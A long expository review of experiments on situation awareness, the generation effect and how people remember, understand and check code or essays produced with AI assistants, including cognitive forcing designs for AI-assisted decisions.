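The experiment in *Situation Awareness in Dynamic Decision Making* varied whether people could see the display while answering questions. The same comparison would show how much a passive operator's memory loss matters. If passive operators did worse than those who made the decisions only when the display was covered, they would have forgotten things they could easily look up. If they were also slower when they could see the display, they would probably have lost track of where to look or what the figures meant.

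Willems and Truitt's controllers answered questions more slowly in heavy traffic when they were only watching, even though they could see the radar. Their loss of awareness was therefore not just an effect of hiding the displays during testing. *Situation Awareness in Dynamic Decision Making* cites an estimate that forgetting causes about 9 per cent of errors in awareness. This suggests that most errors have other causes, although it is hard to tell forgetting from never having noticed.

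### What if the watcher sees exactly what the decider saw?

Deciders and watchers are often hard to compare because they see different events. In Willems and Truitt's experiment, for example, the traffic may have developed differently when the controllers weren't directing it.

A yoked design removes this difference. The experimenter pairs each watcher with a decider and shows the watcher exactly what the decider's choices produced, in the same order. In air traffic control, one controller could direct a scenario while a computer recorded it, and a second could then watch the recording. If the second controller knew less afterwards, a difference in traffic could not be the reason.

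Markant and Gureckis (2014), in *Is it better to select or to receive?*, used this design to study how people learn categories. In one version of the task, people learn which antennas receive channel 1 and which receive channel 2. Some participants chose the examples they saw, and others received examples without choosing. In a third, yoked group, each person saw the exact sequence that one of the choosers had selected.

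Choosing might improve learning by making people more motivated and attentive. Markant and Gureckis proposed that it helps because people choose examples that test their own current hypothesis. They used existing models of how people test hypotheses to show that choosing examples this way could be more effective than watching another person's selections.

To see why, suppose that antennas range in size from 0 to 100, that those larger than 40 receive channel 1, and that tilt makes no difference. A learner who suspects that size matters keeps the tilt constant and tries sizes 50, 25, 37 and 43. The learner then knows that the boundary lies between 37 and 43, a range 6 wide. Four sizes picked at random would leave a range about 38 wide on average.

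A yoked watcher who was also thinking about size would learn as much from these four antennas as the chooser. A watcher who suspected that size and tilt worked together would learn much less, because the tilt never changed and the watcher couldn't ask for an antenna that would test that idea. This watcher would fall behind without forgetting anything or losing attention.

Markant and Gureckis found that performance varied systematically with the learner's role in collecting the information and with the abstract structure of the problem, so choosing what to collect does not help equally with every problem. MacDonald and Frank (2016) replicated the advantage of active learning in an abstract concept task. Sobel and Kushnir (2006) had similarly found that people learned a causal structure better from data they generated themselves than from data others generated.

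These experiments tested whether people had learned a general rule, but a controller also has to know about particular aircraft. *Decision uncertainty during hypothesis testing enhances memory accuracy for incidental information* (2023) comes closer to this problem. Its example is a shopper who expects to find milk in the back corner of a new shop, doesn't find it there, and has to guess again. It found that people remembered incidental information more accurately when they had been uncertain about their decisions.

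Earlier researchers suggested that exploring improves memory because people connect new information with what they already know, keep track of how well they know it, or attend to it selectively. None of these is a generation effect, and the last is an attention explanation. Even if deciders remembered more than their yoked watchers, that result alone would not show why.

Researchers could tell each watching controller, before every instruction, which problem the deciding controller was trying to solve. If the watchers then knew as much as the deciders, the earlier gap would have come from not knowing what the instructions were for. If they still knew less, memory or attention would be a more likely cause.

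### A programmer reviews 300 lines of code

The same explanations apply to a programmer who reviews AI-written code. Suppose an online shop loses sales because its bank's computer sometimes fails to respond. A programmer asks an AI to make the shop's software retry failed payments, and the AI returns a 300-line change. The programmer has to read the change and decide whether to add it to the software.

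The new code sends each payment request up to three times. Every request carries a reference number, and the bank ignores a second request with the same number so that nobody pays twice. But line 40 creates a new number for each attempt, and line 210 sends it to the bank. If the bank takes the money and its reply gets lost, the shop will send the request again with a different number, and the customer will pay twice.

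A reviewer who notices that line 40 runs on every attempt has Level 1 awareness. Realising that the bank will treat each attempt as a separate payment is Level 2, and predicting that a lost reply will cause a double charge is Level 3.

Wickens links the roles of working memory and long-term memory in awareness to how fast a situation changes. An aircraft's altitude can change within a minute, but code under review need not change at all, and a reviewer who forgets a line can scroll back to it. Forgetting should therefore be less of a problem for a reviewer than for an air traffic controller. Remembering the code may not even indicate that the reviewer understands it. Gronlund and colleagues cite a 1984 study in which Adelson found that novice programmers sometimes remembered irrelevant details of a task better than experts did.

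However, the code doesn't contain everything the reviewer may need to know. The shop could queue failed payments and retry them overnight, but nothing in the 300 lines explains why it doesn't. The code also treats a request with no reply as failed, and this assumption may not be written down anywhere. A programmer who had designed the change would have had a chance to think about both.

If the reviewer doesn't know why the code has no queue because they never saw the reasons, this is not a generation effect, since they had nothing to forget. To test for a generation effect, an experimenter would have to give the reviewer a written list of the reasons and later check whether the reviewer remembered them less well than a programmer who had worked them out.

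#### Finding the fault

The generation effect predicts little about whether the reviewer will find the fault, because the faulty lines are in full view. It would matter only if the reviewer needed to remember an earlier decision, such as how the bank should recognise a repeated payment.

Depth of processing predicts that success will depend on what the reviewer checks. A reviewer who checks only for clear names and the shop's style could read all 300 lines and miss the double charge. One who considers what happens if the bank's reply gets lost should find it about as often as a programmer who had made the decisions.

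On the working memory explanation, this fault is hard to find because lines 40 and 210 are too far apart to fit on one screen. The reviewer has to remember how the code creates the number while reading the code that uses it. Faults within a single line should be easier to find, and showing the two passages side by side should help.

If reviewers have disengaged, they should miss faults within single lines too. They should skim more after a series of faultless changes, and eye tracking would often show that they barely looked at the faulty lines. A demanding question about line 40 should direct their attention there, but it might not make them read the other 299 lines more closely.

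The vigilance decrement should make reviewers less likely to find faults the longer they read. They should do worse on the last hundred lines than on the first hundred, if the experimenter varies the order so that the hardest code doesn't always come last. The decline may be smaller than for someone watching a radar screen, because a reviewer can slow down or take a break.

A more reliable AI could also make the decline worse by making faults rarer. A reviewer who reads 20 changes a day would encounter two faults a day if one change in ten were faulty, but only one fault per five-day week if one in a hundred were.

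#### Remembering the change a week later

The generation effect should matter more to a programmer after a week than to a controller after a few minutes, because the benefit of generating tends to be larger after more than a day. Reviewers should remember the design decisions less well than the person who made them, even if both studied the code equally carefully. A programmer who told the AI to make three attempts and left the other decisions to it should also remember the number of attempts better than those decisions.

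Depth of processing predicts that a reviewer who traced a payment through the code will remember how it works about as well as the person who designed it. Working memory should make little direct difference, because nobody will have kept the code in mind for a week. Disengaged reviewers should remember little of any part they skimmed. Reviewers who grew tired should best remember the parts they reviewed first.

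The measurement dispute applies here too. An experimenter could close the file and ask the reviewer how many times the shop tries a payment. The experimenter could also leave the file open and time how long the reviewer takes to find where the code creates the reference number, or ask what would happen if the bank's reply got lost. A reviewer who failed the first test but did well on the other two would have forgotten something easy to look up and kept most of what the job requires.

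Asking reviewers how well they understood the change would be less useful. According to *Measuring Situation Awareness*, most studies found no significant correlation between people's results on probes and their scores on the most common scale for rating their own awareness. Self-ratings may partly reflect confidence or workload.

#### Repairing the code

Suppose customers then complain that they have paid twice, and the reviewer has to repair the code. The reviewer can reread the code, so knowing where to look may help more than remembering what it says. The generation account predicts that a programmer who decided how the shop should create reference numbers should find the relevant lines sooner. That programmer should also be less likely to replace the repeated attempts with an overnight queue, because they have already ruled that option out.

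On the depth account, this advantage should disappear if the reviewer has worked out how the parts of the code fit together. Working memory should limit anyone whose repair involves many lines that are far apart, so a diagram of how those lines connect should help both the designer and the reviewer.

Disengaged reviewers would start slowly because they would be reading much of the code properly for the first time. But the complaints would give them a reason to concentrate, so they should do about as well as a competent programmer new to the code. Reviewers who had tired during the original review should be rested by now and have trouble mainly with the parts they reviewed last.

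Reviewers may repair code slowly because they rarely write it and are out of practice, or because approving code is poor preparation for changing it, so a slow repair alone would not identify the cause. An experimenter could also have the same reviewers and designers repair similar code that they had never seen. If reviewers were just as slow with the code they had reviewed, the review had given them little useful knowledge of it. If designers repaired the unfamiliar code faster than reviewers did, differences in skill would explain at least part of the gap.

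A yoked experiment would make the comparison fairer. One programmer would make the design decisions and have an AI write the code, and another would review the same 300 lines. Neither would type the code, so typing could not explain any difference between them. Half of the reviewers could also receive a list of the decisions and the reasons for them. If these reviewers repaired the code as well as the designers did, the other reviewers probably lacked information. If the reviewers with the list could explain the reasons on the day of the review but not a week later, they had forgotten them.

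## What happens to people who review work that an AI has written?

People who produce code or text with AI tend to remember less of it than people who write it themselves. They may also be worse at understanding it and finding errors in it, though the evidence for this is less consistent. The reason is hard to establish because people who hand work to an AI both generate less of it and usually spend less time on it. In nearly all of the experiments, participants had asked for the work or helped to write it, so the results apply less directly to someone reviewing AI-written work that a colleague requested.

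### Finding errors

#### Proofreading one's own essay

Writers can be worse than other people at checking their own prose while the text is still fresh. The generation effect might suggest otherwise, because writers remember their own work best.

In an experiment published in 1993, people spent half an hour writing an essay about student life and began proofreading 20 minutes later. They looked for errors such as "like" instead of "life" in "The best part of student like is socializing". They caught fewer errors in their own essays than in unfamiliar essays by others.

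Familiarity sometimes helped. People who had first read an error-free copy of someone else's essay caught more errors in it than people who had never seen it. After a second experiment, with two weeks between writing and proofreading, the researchers concluded that the writers' difficulty probably came from extreme familiarity with the text rather than anything special about having written it.

A likely reason is that writers know what each sentence is supposed to say. Someone who has just written about student life expects the word "life" and may see it even when the page has "like", whereas a stranger has to read the word to know what it is. In later experiments, writing a text made it feel more familiar than studying its surface or its meaning did, which fits this explanation.

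Generating something may therefore help people remember it but make them worse at checking it. In the shop's payment code, a programmer who meant every attempt to carry the same reference number might glance at the faulty line 40 and see what they intended. A reviewer with no such intention has to work out what the line does.

If so, leaving the writing to an AI could make people better at checking it. But someone who asks an AI for code also has an intention, which may affect how they read the result. Misprints also differ from errors of logic, because a proofreader can catch "student like" from a single sentence, while nobody can spot the double charge without considering how the bank treats repeated requests.

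#### Planted errors in code

In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026) compared how well people find errors in their own code and in code they produced with AI. They gave 35 students, academics and professional developers three short Java programming problems: removing the last line break from a piece of text, converting percentages into grades, and calculating invoices. Each participant solved one problem without AI and another with an AI chatbot, and only read the description of the remaining one.

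Participants did not know a test would follow. Oertel and colleagues then planted errors in the code, for example by changing a plus to a minus, and asked participants to find them by reading. Each of the participant's two solutions contained four errors, and a ready-made solution to the third problem contained five.

| Measure | Wrote the code without AI | Produced it with the chatbot | Had never seen the code |
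|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors found | 88.5% | 80% | 66.9% |
| Average time spent searching | 2 min 3 s | 2 min 33 s | 4 min 8 s |
| Estimated time per error found | 32.5 s | 41.6 s | 87.2 s |
| Share of marks that were false alarms | 2.4% | 3.4% | 12.7% |
| Share of found errors that participants noticed by remembering the original | 59.3% | 34.3% | Does not apply |

The difference in time per error between the first two columns was barely statistically significant, but the advantage of both over unfamiliar code was much clearer.

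Memory could account for most of the difference in how many errors people found. If we exclude the errors that participants said they noticed by remembering the original, they found roughly 76 per cent of the rest in code they had written and 72 per cent in code from the chatbot. This calculation is rough because people may not know why they noticed an error, and the errors they found from memory may have been the easiest to find.

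Memory was also unusually helpful in this experiment. Oertel and colleagues planted the errors after participants had finished, so anyone who remembered the original could see that a line had changed. The proofreaders who had first read a clean copy of an essay had the same advantage. But when an AI writes a faulty line, the fault is there from the start, so even a reviewer who remembers the line perfectly has to understand the code to see the problem.

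Participants spent about 25 minutes on the problem they solved without AI and 15 minutes on the one they solved with it. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of not generating the code from the effect of spending about ten fewer minutes on the problem.

Participants found fewer errors in the chatbot's code than in their own even though they spent half a minute longer searching it, which gives some reason to doubt that they searched carelessly. Any lack of attention is more likely to have come earlier, while they were producing the code. Ten participants said they had checked the chatbot's code only superficially, and one described the process as "tests pass, zap, done". However, screen recordings showed no obvious difference in how participants tested the two kinds of code.

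Participants could co-write with the chatbot or delegate the whole problem to it. They took longer to find errors if more of their final code came from the chatbot, and if they had pasted more of the problem description into their requests. They were especially slow if both were true. Oertel and colleagues had not planned this analysis. Participants also chose how to work, so those who found the problem difficult may have relied on the chatbot more.

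The chatbot ran Qwen3-32B, an older and fairly small model, with its step-by-step reasoning switched off. Oertel and colleagues tested it ten times with only the description of the grades problem, and its first attempt failed every time, so participants often had something to correct. Five participants said their own mistakes during programming had taught them where to look for errors. A current model would probably solve such problems immediately, and its users might learn less. Oertel and colleagues point out that a better model might also write code closer to what programmers expect, making the code easier to understand.

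The people who had never seen the code were most like independent reviewers, because they had read what the program should do but had neither written the code nor asked for it. They took about twice as long to find each error as people who had worked with the chatbot, so asking for code and fitting it together seems to teach people a good deal about it. But the people new to the code had also spent no time solving the problem, and they had five errors to find instead of four, which may explain some of the difference.

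### Remembering the content

#### A quiz on one's own code

In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, Bergh and Vassar (2026) gave 55 computer science students half an hour to solve three introductory C programming problems. Twenty-nine students could use ChatGPT-4.5, now an older model, and 26 could use Google with its AI features switched off. Without seeing their code, the students then answered ten questions, some about programming in general and others about details of their solutions. They answered the same questions again 48 hours later.

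The ChatGPT group's programs earned 89 per cent of the available marks, compared with 69 per cent for the other group. But the ChatGPT group scored 41 per cent on the quiz, compared with 53 per cent for the other group. Two days later, the scores were 39 and 52 per cent.

In one question, students had to recall a line of code from their own program. Immediately afterwards, 48 per cent of the ChatGPT group and 85 per cent of the other group did so accurately. After two days, 41 per cent of the ChatGPT group could not recall even part of a line, compared with 4 per cent of the other group.

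The 12-point gap on the first quiz is larger than the 7-point average for experiments in which one group generates and another reads. But a generation effect usually grows with time, and this gap hardly grew. Answering the questions once may have helped both groups remember the material, so the second quiz can't isolate the effect of forgetting.

In the ChatGPT group, 15 students delegated the problems by pasting in the instructions or starter code and accepting the answer. The other 14 wrote code themselves and used ChatGPT only to check or debug it. If the benefit comes from generating, the group average may understate how much the 15 who delegated lost. A fair comparison would require the experimenter to assign students to each way of working.

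Time is again a confound, because the ChatGPT group spent about 16 minutes on the three problems and the other group 24. Three ChatGPT users finished the last problem in under a minute, which leaves little time to read the answer. Bergh and Vassar acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of time from that of depth of engagement. They did not adjust their results for time because ChatGPT made the students faster, so an adjustment would have removed part of the effect they wanted to measure.

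Comparing students who use ChatGPT with students who write their own code is a sensible way to estimate ChatGPT's overall effect on memory, but it doesn't identify the cause, because the ChatGPT users may also spend less time on the code. An experimenter could instead have them study the finished code until they had spent as long on it as the students who wrote their own. Any remaining gap in memory would be better evidence for a generation effect, although people can study code without thinking much about it.

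Bergh and Vassar used an eye tracker, but they analysed pupil size as a sign of mental effort. They did not analyse where students looked, which might have shown whether the ChatGPT users read what they submitted. Changes in pupil size over the session did not differ reliably between the groups, but the students' own ratings of effort did. Both groups reported more effort as the problems got harder, with a smaller increase in the ChatGPT group.

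Not every experiment has found a loss of memory. Bergh and Vassar describe an early study of beginners learning to program in Python, in which AI improved the beginners' code but did not reliably change what they retained, immediately or a week later.

#### When people know they will need to remember

Some of the loss may occur because people see no reason to remember what a machine can supply. Cognitive offloading means using something outside one's head to reduce mental work, as when people put appointments in a calendar. Oertel and colleagues describe three experiments on it by Grinschgl and colleagues, each with 172 participants. Offloading improved participants' immediate performance but lowered their scores on a surprise memory test.

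When participants knew about the test in advance but had to offload anyway, the loss almost disappeared. Under a strict generation account, some of it should remain, because these participants still didn't do the work themselves. The result is closer to what Storm and colleagues found with students who learned to read as effectively as they generated. If Bergh and Vassar's students expected to be marked only on their code, they did not get this opportunity on their first quiz.

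#### Quoting an essay

In 2025, Kosmyna and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab reported a study in which 54 people wrote essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or without help, while scalp electrodes recorded their brain activity. *PAUSE* (2026), a paper about a tool for reflecting on one's use of AI, notes that the ChatGPT users showed the weakest connectivity across brain networks involved in memory and attention, felt the least ownership of their essays, and had impaired recall of what they had written. According to Bergh and Vassar, these users also had difficulty quoting from their essays.

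The generation effect would predict difficulty with quoting if much of the wording came from ChatGPT. But someone who pasted in a paragraph without reading it would have the same difficulty as someone who read it carefully and later forgot the wording. The ChatGPT users delegated or co-wrote their essays, depending on how much of its text they kept. They generated less of the wording themselves and may also have spent less time and attention on it, so the comparison doesn't separate these causes. The brain recordings don't separate them either, since weaker connectivity could accompany any of them.

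Quotation is also a narrow test. A writer who can't repeat a sentence may still be able to explain and defend the argument, and a reviewer usually needs the argument.

The sample was small for a comparison of three ways of writing. If the groups were equal in size, each had 18 people, which gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of nearly one standard deviation and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one. The evidence for lasting effects is weaker still. Participants who had used ChatGPT seemed less engaged when they later wrote without it, but only 18 people took part in this final session.

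In *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*, Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) argue for a more conservative interpretation of Kosmyna and colleagues' results. Kosmyna's study is a preprint and used a ChatGPT model from 2025 or earlier. It adds some support to Bergh and Vassar's finding that people remember less of what they produce with AI, but does little to explain why.

### Remembering who wrote it

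A reviewer may remember a piece of work but not which parts the AI supplied. In *The AI Memory Gap*, Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of source memory with 184 adults in Britain and the United States. Participants gave five short ideas for solving each of eight problems, such as how to reduce plastic waste in the oceans, and then wrote a sentence expanding on each of their 40 ideas.

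Participants worked alone on half of the ideas and half of the sentences, and used a chatbot for the rest. The chatbot ran gpt-4.1-mini, a small and now older model. Participants had to copy its text and could delete words but not add any, so they were selecting its work rather than co-writing. About six days later, they saw their 40 sentences mixed with 20 new ones. For each sentence they remembered working on, they decided whether the idea behind it was their own or came with AI support, and then did the same for the sentence itself.

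| Source of the idea | Source of the sentence | Correct about the idea | Correct about the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participant | Participant | 92.4% | 91.5% |
| AI | Participant | 37.7% | 79.0% |
| Participant | AI | 64.0% | 80.0% |
| AI | AI | 79.3% | 89.2% |

These estimates come from a statistical model that allows for differences between people. The most striking is the 37.7 per cent, which is below the 50 per cent that random guessing would give. So when people had written a sentence about an AI's idea, they usually claimed the idea as their own.

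People who remember who wrote the sentence may assume that the idea had the same source. They would then be right only when one source supplied both, which would explain why accuracy was much higher when the AI supplied both the idea and the sentence. If so, a correct answer in those cases doesn't show that the person remembered where the idea came from.

Zindulka and colleagues tried to separate memory from guessing with a mathematical model. Suppose someone recognises a sentence and remembers the source of the idea behind it with probability *s*. If they don't remember, they guess "AI" with probability *g*. They correctly attribute an AI's idea to the AI with probability *s* + (1 − *s*)*g*.

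For ideas, Zindulka and colleagues estimated *s* at 0.39 and *g* at 0.43, which implies about 65 per cent of answers would be correct. Someone with no memory for the source would still be right 43 per cent of the time. For sentences, they estimated *s* at 0.62. But the model treats all of a person's ideas alike, so it can't reproduce the large differences between the rows of the table.

The estimate for sentences may also reflect more than memory. Participants had the sentences in front of them, and 58 per cent said features of the writing, such as tone, grammar or British spelling, could help them decide. They did not see the original short ideas again, so they had fewer clues about where those came from.

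Participants were poor judges of their own accuracy. They rated their confidence about the source of an idea at around 80 out of 100 whenever AI was involved, even for sentences they had written about an AI's idea, where they were mostly wrong about the source. For those sentences, they were slightly more confident when wrong than when right.

#### Does this reflect the generation effect?

Participants were also less likely to remember having worked on a sentence if AI had been involved. The odds fell by about 40 per cent when AI supplied the idea and by about 70 per cent when it supplied the sentence. They saw the sentence in the test, so it makes sense that writing it mattered more. Slamecka and Graf found a similar pattern with pairs of words.

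The same people worked with and without AI, so differences in ability or general motivation can't explain the loss. It could still come from differences in time and attention, because copying a sentence is quicker than composing one. People also alternated between their own sentences and the AI's, as in experiments with mixed word lists, so they may have favoured their own.

People who forget that an idea came from an AI could be less likely to check it later. For example, an AI might suggest treating every payment request without a reply as failed, and a programmer might write the code for it. A week later, the programmer may remember this as their own decision and see no need to question it. Writing the code would have helped the programmer remember it, but obscured the fact that the assumption came from the AI.

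### Understanding the work

#### Learning a new library

Someone can forget the wording of a program and still understand how it works. In a 2026 experiment, Shen and Tamkin had 52 software engineers work with a Python library (a collection of ready-made code) that was new to them, with or without an AI assistant. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), which surveys experiments of this kind, reports that the engineers with AI scored 17 per cent lower on a later quiz, a difference of 0.74 standard deviations. If the groups were equal in size, the true difference could plausibly be from about 0.2 to 1.3 standard deviations.

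The engineers with AI did not finish significantly faster, so less time on the task is a less convincing explanation here than in the experiments by Oertel and colleagues or by Bergh and Vassar. It is still possible, because someone who spends ten minutes writing requests to an assistant spends little of that time thinking about the library. The experiment also can't separate the effect of not generating the code from the effect of not paying attention to it, since the assistant allowed the engineers to skip both.

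Shen and Tamkin used screen recordings to classify how the engineers worked with the assistant. Those who stayed engaged with the work while using AI tended to preserve their learning, while those who delegated the coding tended to lose it. This fits the depth of processing explanation. But the engineers chose how to use the assistant, and those who stayed engaged may have been more curious or more capable to begin with.

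The study appeared in January 2026, so the AI assistant it used is older than the models programmers use now. Its quiz tested knowledge of the library rather than of a particular piece of AI-written work. An engineer might learn little about a library in general and still understand a 300-line change well enough to approve it.

#### Why the code is there

In an experiment by Balepur and colleagues (2026), which Oertel and colleagues describe, 54 students built a website using either a chatbot or a coding agent, an AI system that can carry out larger parts of the programming by itself. The students who used the agent scored substantially lower when they had to recall their code or explain what it was for.

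Both groups had AI, so the study compared co-writing with fuller delegation. Questions about the purpose of code are particularly relevant to reviewers, but students who did badly on them may never have learned that purpose. Missing information, less time or less attention could explain the result as easily as a generation effect.

Oertel and colleagues also describe two smaller experiments in which AI did not clearly reduce understanding. With 15 participants, Qiao and colleagues found that the coding assistant GitHub Copilot helped people work on an existing program but did not improve their understanding of it. Participants who often checked its suggestions tended to understand the program better. With 21 participants, Alakmeh and colleagues found no major difference in understanding between working with and without AI. Experiments this small could easily miss a moderate loss of understanding.

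#### Do people know what they don't understand?

The controllers in Willems and Truitt's study did not notice that they knew less about traffic they had only watched. Programmers may be somewhat better at noticing this. Before participants searched for errors, Oertel and colleagues asked them to rate how well they understood each of their two solutions. Of the 33 who gave usable answers, 12 rated their understanding higher for the code they had written without AI, three rated it higher for the chatbot's code, and 18 gave both the same rating. Higher ratings were associated with finding errors faster.

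In later interviews, all 33 participants agreed that they generally understand AI-written code less well than their own. But by then they had searched both programs for errors and learned what the study was about, which may have influenced their answers. One participant said human code was easier to understand and gave the ready-made solution as an example, although an AI had written that solution too.

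If programmers know they understand a piece of code poorly, they can decide whether it matters. Eleven of those interviewed were more comfortable giving an AI work that was simple, easy to check or not critical. Seven asked for smaller pieces of code at a time. These are reports of what people usually do, so we can't tell whether the strategies work.

#### Solutions or explanations

Other experiments have produced conflicting results on whether AI harms learning. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) reports that access to an assistant raised the scores of 211 people by 0.27 standard deviations on a supervised test taken without AI. Most of the gain remained after a week. In a set of trials with 1,222 participants, assistance improved immediate performance but lowered later unaided performance by about 0.42 standard deviations. In a 2025 experiment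 with 117 people, ChatGPT improved essays but made no detectable difference to what participants learned.

These results might differ because people used AI in different ways. In Contractor and Reyes's experiment, the gains were concentrated among people who asked the assistant to explain concepts, while people who had it generate text lost their gains once they could no longer use it. In the larger set of trials, the harm was concentrated among people who asked for solutions rather than hints. Both patterns resemble what Shen and Tamkin found.

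They also have the same weakness. The experimenters randomly assigned access to AI, but participants decided what to ask it for. People who already understand a subject may be more likely to ask for an explanation, while those who are lost or in a hurry may ask for the answer.

In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), a study of logic puzzles, people who had asked for AI help later solved 3.42 items a minute without it, compared with 3.86 for people who had never asked. Asking for help may have prevented them from learning, but people who were slower at the puzzles also had more reason to ask. The researchers adjusted statistically for each person's initial ability, which is better than comparing raw averages but can't rule out every other difference between the groups.

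Evidence from ordinary study habits suggests that time spent studying affects retention. *PAUSE* describes an analysis of 3.2 million interactions with tutoring software over ten years. After ChatGPT's release, students spent much less time on the kinds of problems AI could solve, and later did worse on supervised tests of retention. They may have generated fewer answers themselves, but they also spent less time studying, and either could have lowered their scores.

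## Does making people decide before they see the machine's answer help?

In some experiments, people reject more of a machine's wrong answers if they have to decide for themselves first. But a short delay may work as well, and deciding first takes time and doesn't always improve the final decision.

Remedies like this can also help test the explanations for lost awareness. If passive operators know less because they don't generate decisions, producing an answer first should restore their awareness. But if the cause is inattention, any prompt that brings them back to the evidence should work just as well. Answering first could help under either explanation, because people usually have to look at the evidence to produce an answer, so we also need to know whether prompts that don't require an answer work equally well.

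### Answering first, waiting or asking

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) studied cognitive forcing functions, which interrupt quick judgements and push people to think before accepting advice. Participants saw a photograph of a meal and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI suggested replacements and explained them. On a quarter of the questions, it suggested replacing the wrong ingredient.

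Each of the 199 participants tried two designs. Two of the designs tested showed the AI's suggestion immediately. In the three forcing designs, participants either answered first and could then revise, waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, or clicked a button if they wanted to see it. Others worked without AI.

| Measure | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
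| Chose the right ingredient to replace, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Chose the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | Does not apply | 64% | 48% |
| Rated complexity of the system (out of 5) | 3.19 | 2.64 | 2.95 |

The forcing designs helped when the AI was wrong but did not reliably improve scores overall. Judging by the figures, when the AI was right, people chose the right ingredient about 67 per cent of the time with the forcing designs and 72 per cent without them, so people using the designs may also have rejected some good advice.

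The three forcing designs did not differ reliably from one another. At face value, producing an answer helped no more than waiting 30 seconds, which favours the attention explanation. But only about 44 people used each design, and each person saw three wrong suggestions, so the experiment could have missed a moderate difference. Buçinca and colleagues also expected people to form their own answers while they waited, so people in the waiting design may have generated answers too.

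Forgetting can't explain the remaining errors. On questions the AI got wrong, people without AI found the right ingredient 49 per cent of the time, and people who answered before seeing its suggestion presumably did about as well at first. If their final answers were typical of the forcing designs, at least four in ten of those who started with the right answer changed it. They had chosen it moments earlier, so they probably trusted the AI more than themselves.

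#### Who benefits?

Buçinca and colleagues also divided participants by how much they enjoy mental effort, a trait called need for cognition. Among those who enjoyed it more, the forcing designs reduced agreement with wrong suggestions from 77 to 57 per cent. Among the rest, agreement fell from 50 to 37 per cent, but this change was not reliable.

Buçinca and colleagues concluded that the benefit went mainly to the first group. The evidence for this is mixed, because both groups became much better at finding the right ingredient when the AI was wrong (from 8 to 29 per cent in the first group and from 9 to 26 per cent in the second). The first group also trusted the forcing designs less and was less keen to use them, while the second group's ratings barely changed, so the people who gained most may be the most likely to switch such a feature off.

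Forcing functions don't always work. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes a study with 373 participants in which three forcing functions failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations about psychiatric patients' risk of violence, particularly among people with a low need for cognition.

### When doctors decide first

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, found no overall advantage in deciding first. Seventy American doctors had an hour to work through up to six written cases with a system that ran on GPT-4, now an old model. Forty-three answered each case using conventional resources, then saw the AI's analysis and could change their answers. The other 27 saw the AI's analysis first.

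The doctors who decided first scored 75 per cent before they saw the AI's analysis and 82 per cent afterwards. Those who saw the analysis first scored 85 per cent. The three-point difference was not reliable, but the trial was too small to detect a difference of less than about ten points. On the final diagnosis and next steps, however, the doctors who saw the AI's analysis first did 8.9 points better, a reliable difference.

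One possible reason is that the doctors' answers influenced the AI. When doctors went first, the system gave their answers to the AI, which was supposed to analyse the case independently. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses 48 per cent of the time when the doctor went first, and 3 per cent of the time when the AI went first. The doctors who decided first may therefore have received a less useful second opinion. Designers could avoid this by withholding the doctor's answer until the AI has finished its own analysis.

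The AI was also very accurate, scoring close to 90 per cent by itself, so the doctors had few wrong answers to reject. In Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, the forcing designs helped only when the AI was wrong.

Doctors took an average of 688 seconds per case when they decided first, compared with 631 when the AI went first. The difference was reliable only after Everett and colleagues excluded six doctors who had not followed the instructions, which increased it to 92 seconds. Comparing one's own options with a machine's is extra work, which may also be why Kaber and Endsley's students dealt with fewer boxes when they and the computer both generated options.

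### Sticking to a first answer

People who commit to an answer may give it too much weight later. According to *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), people often discount advice far from their first judgement, but clinicians in one study moved towards an algorithm's estimates even when they strongly disagreed.

Confidence in the first answer also affects whether people switch to the machine's. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) includes an exploratory analysis of 206 cases in which 27 people's first answers differed from an AI's. Each extra point of confidence on a five-point scale reduced the odds of adopting the AI's answer by 42 per cent. For example, someone with a 50 per cent chance of switching would have about a 37 per cent chance if they were one point more confident. The analysis allowed for whether each answer was right, so the effect was not just due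 to confident people having better answers.

Some attachment to a first answer is reasonable. In the pathology study *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), experts gave slightly more weight to their own first assessment than to the AI's advice when making their final estimates. Roughly equal weights are sensible if the expert and the AI are about equally accurate and make different mistakes, but not if one is much more accurate than the other.

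### Working alone before asking a chatbot

Most of these experiments measure whether people accept advice rather than what they remember. *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (Zhi, Kumar and Lee, 2026) included a memory test. Its 393 participants imagined being on a city council and wrote an essay on whether to accept a company's offer to deal with water it had contaminated. They had seven documents and either 10 or 30 minutes. They could use a chatbot running GPT-4o, also an old model, for the first third of the time, the last third, all of it or none of it.

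Afterwards, participants summarised as many of the documents as they could from memory. They received one point for each correct summary and half a point for a partly correct one. Essays earned points mainly for valid arguments and for referring to the documents.

| Chatbot available | Essay score, 10 minutes | Essay score, 30 minutes | Recall score, 10 minutes | Recall score, 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
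| First third | 3.80 | 4.51 | 1.96 | 2.23 |
| Throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 | 1.85 | 2.03 |
| Last third | 1.86 | 5.77 | 1.94 | 2.56 |
| Never | 2.75 | 5.76 | 2.11 | 2.99 |

People who had the chatbot first and people who had it last spent equal time without it, so only the order differed. Among those given 30 minutes, people who had the chatbot last scored 0.33 points higher on recall, a difference of about one standard error that could easily be chance. The only reliable difference in recall was between people who always had the chatbot and people who never did, and only when they had 30 minutes.

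Recall of the documents is also an indirect test of the generation effect, because participants had only read them. A better test would have asked participants to recall their own arguments. Differences in reading could explain the recall scores as well as the generation effect does. When people had 30 minutes rather than 10, those who began alone looked at many more documents while writing, but those who had the chatbot from the start looked at hardly any more.

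When people had only 10 minutes to write an essay, those who had to start without the chatbot wrote reliably worse essays than those who had it from the beginning. A reviewer with a queue of AI-written work could face the same problem.

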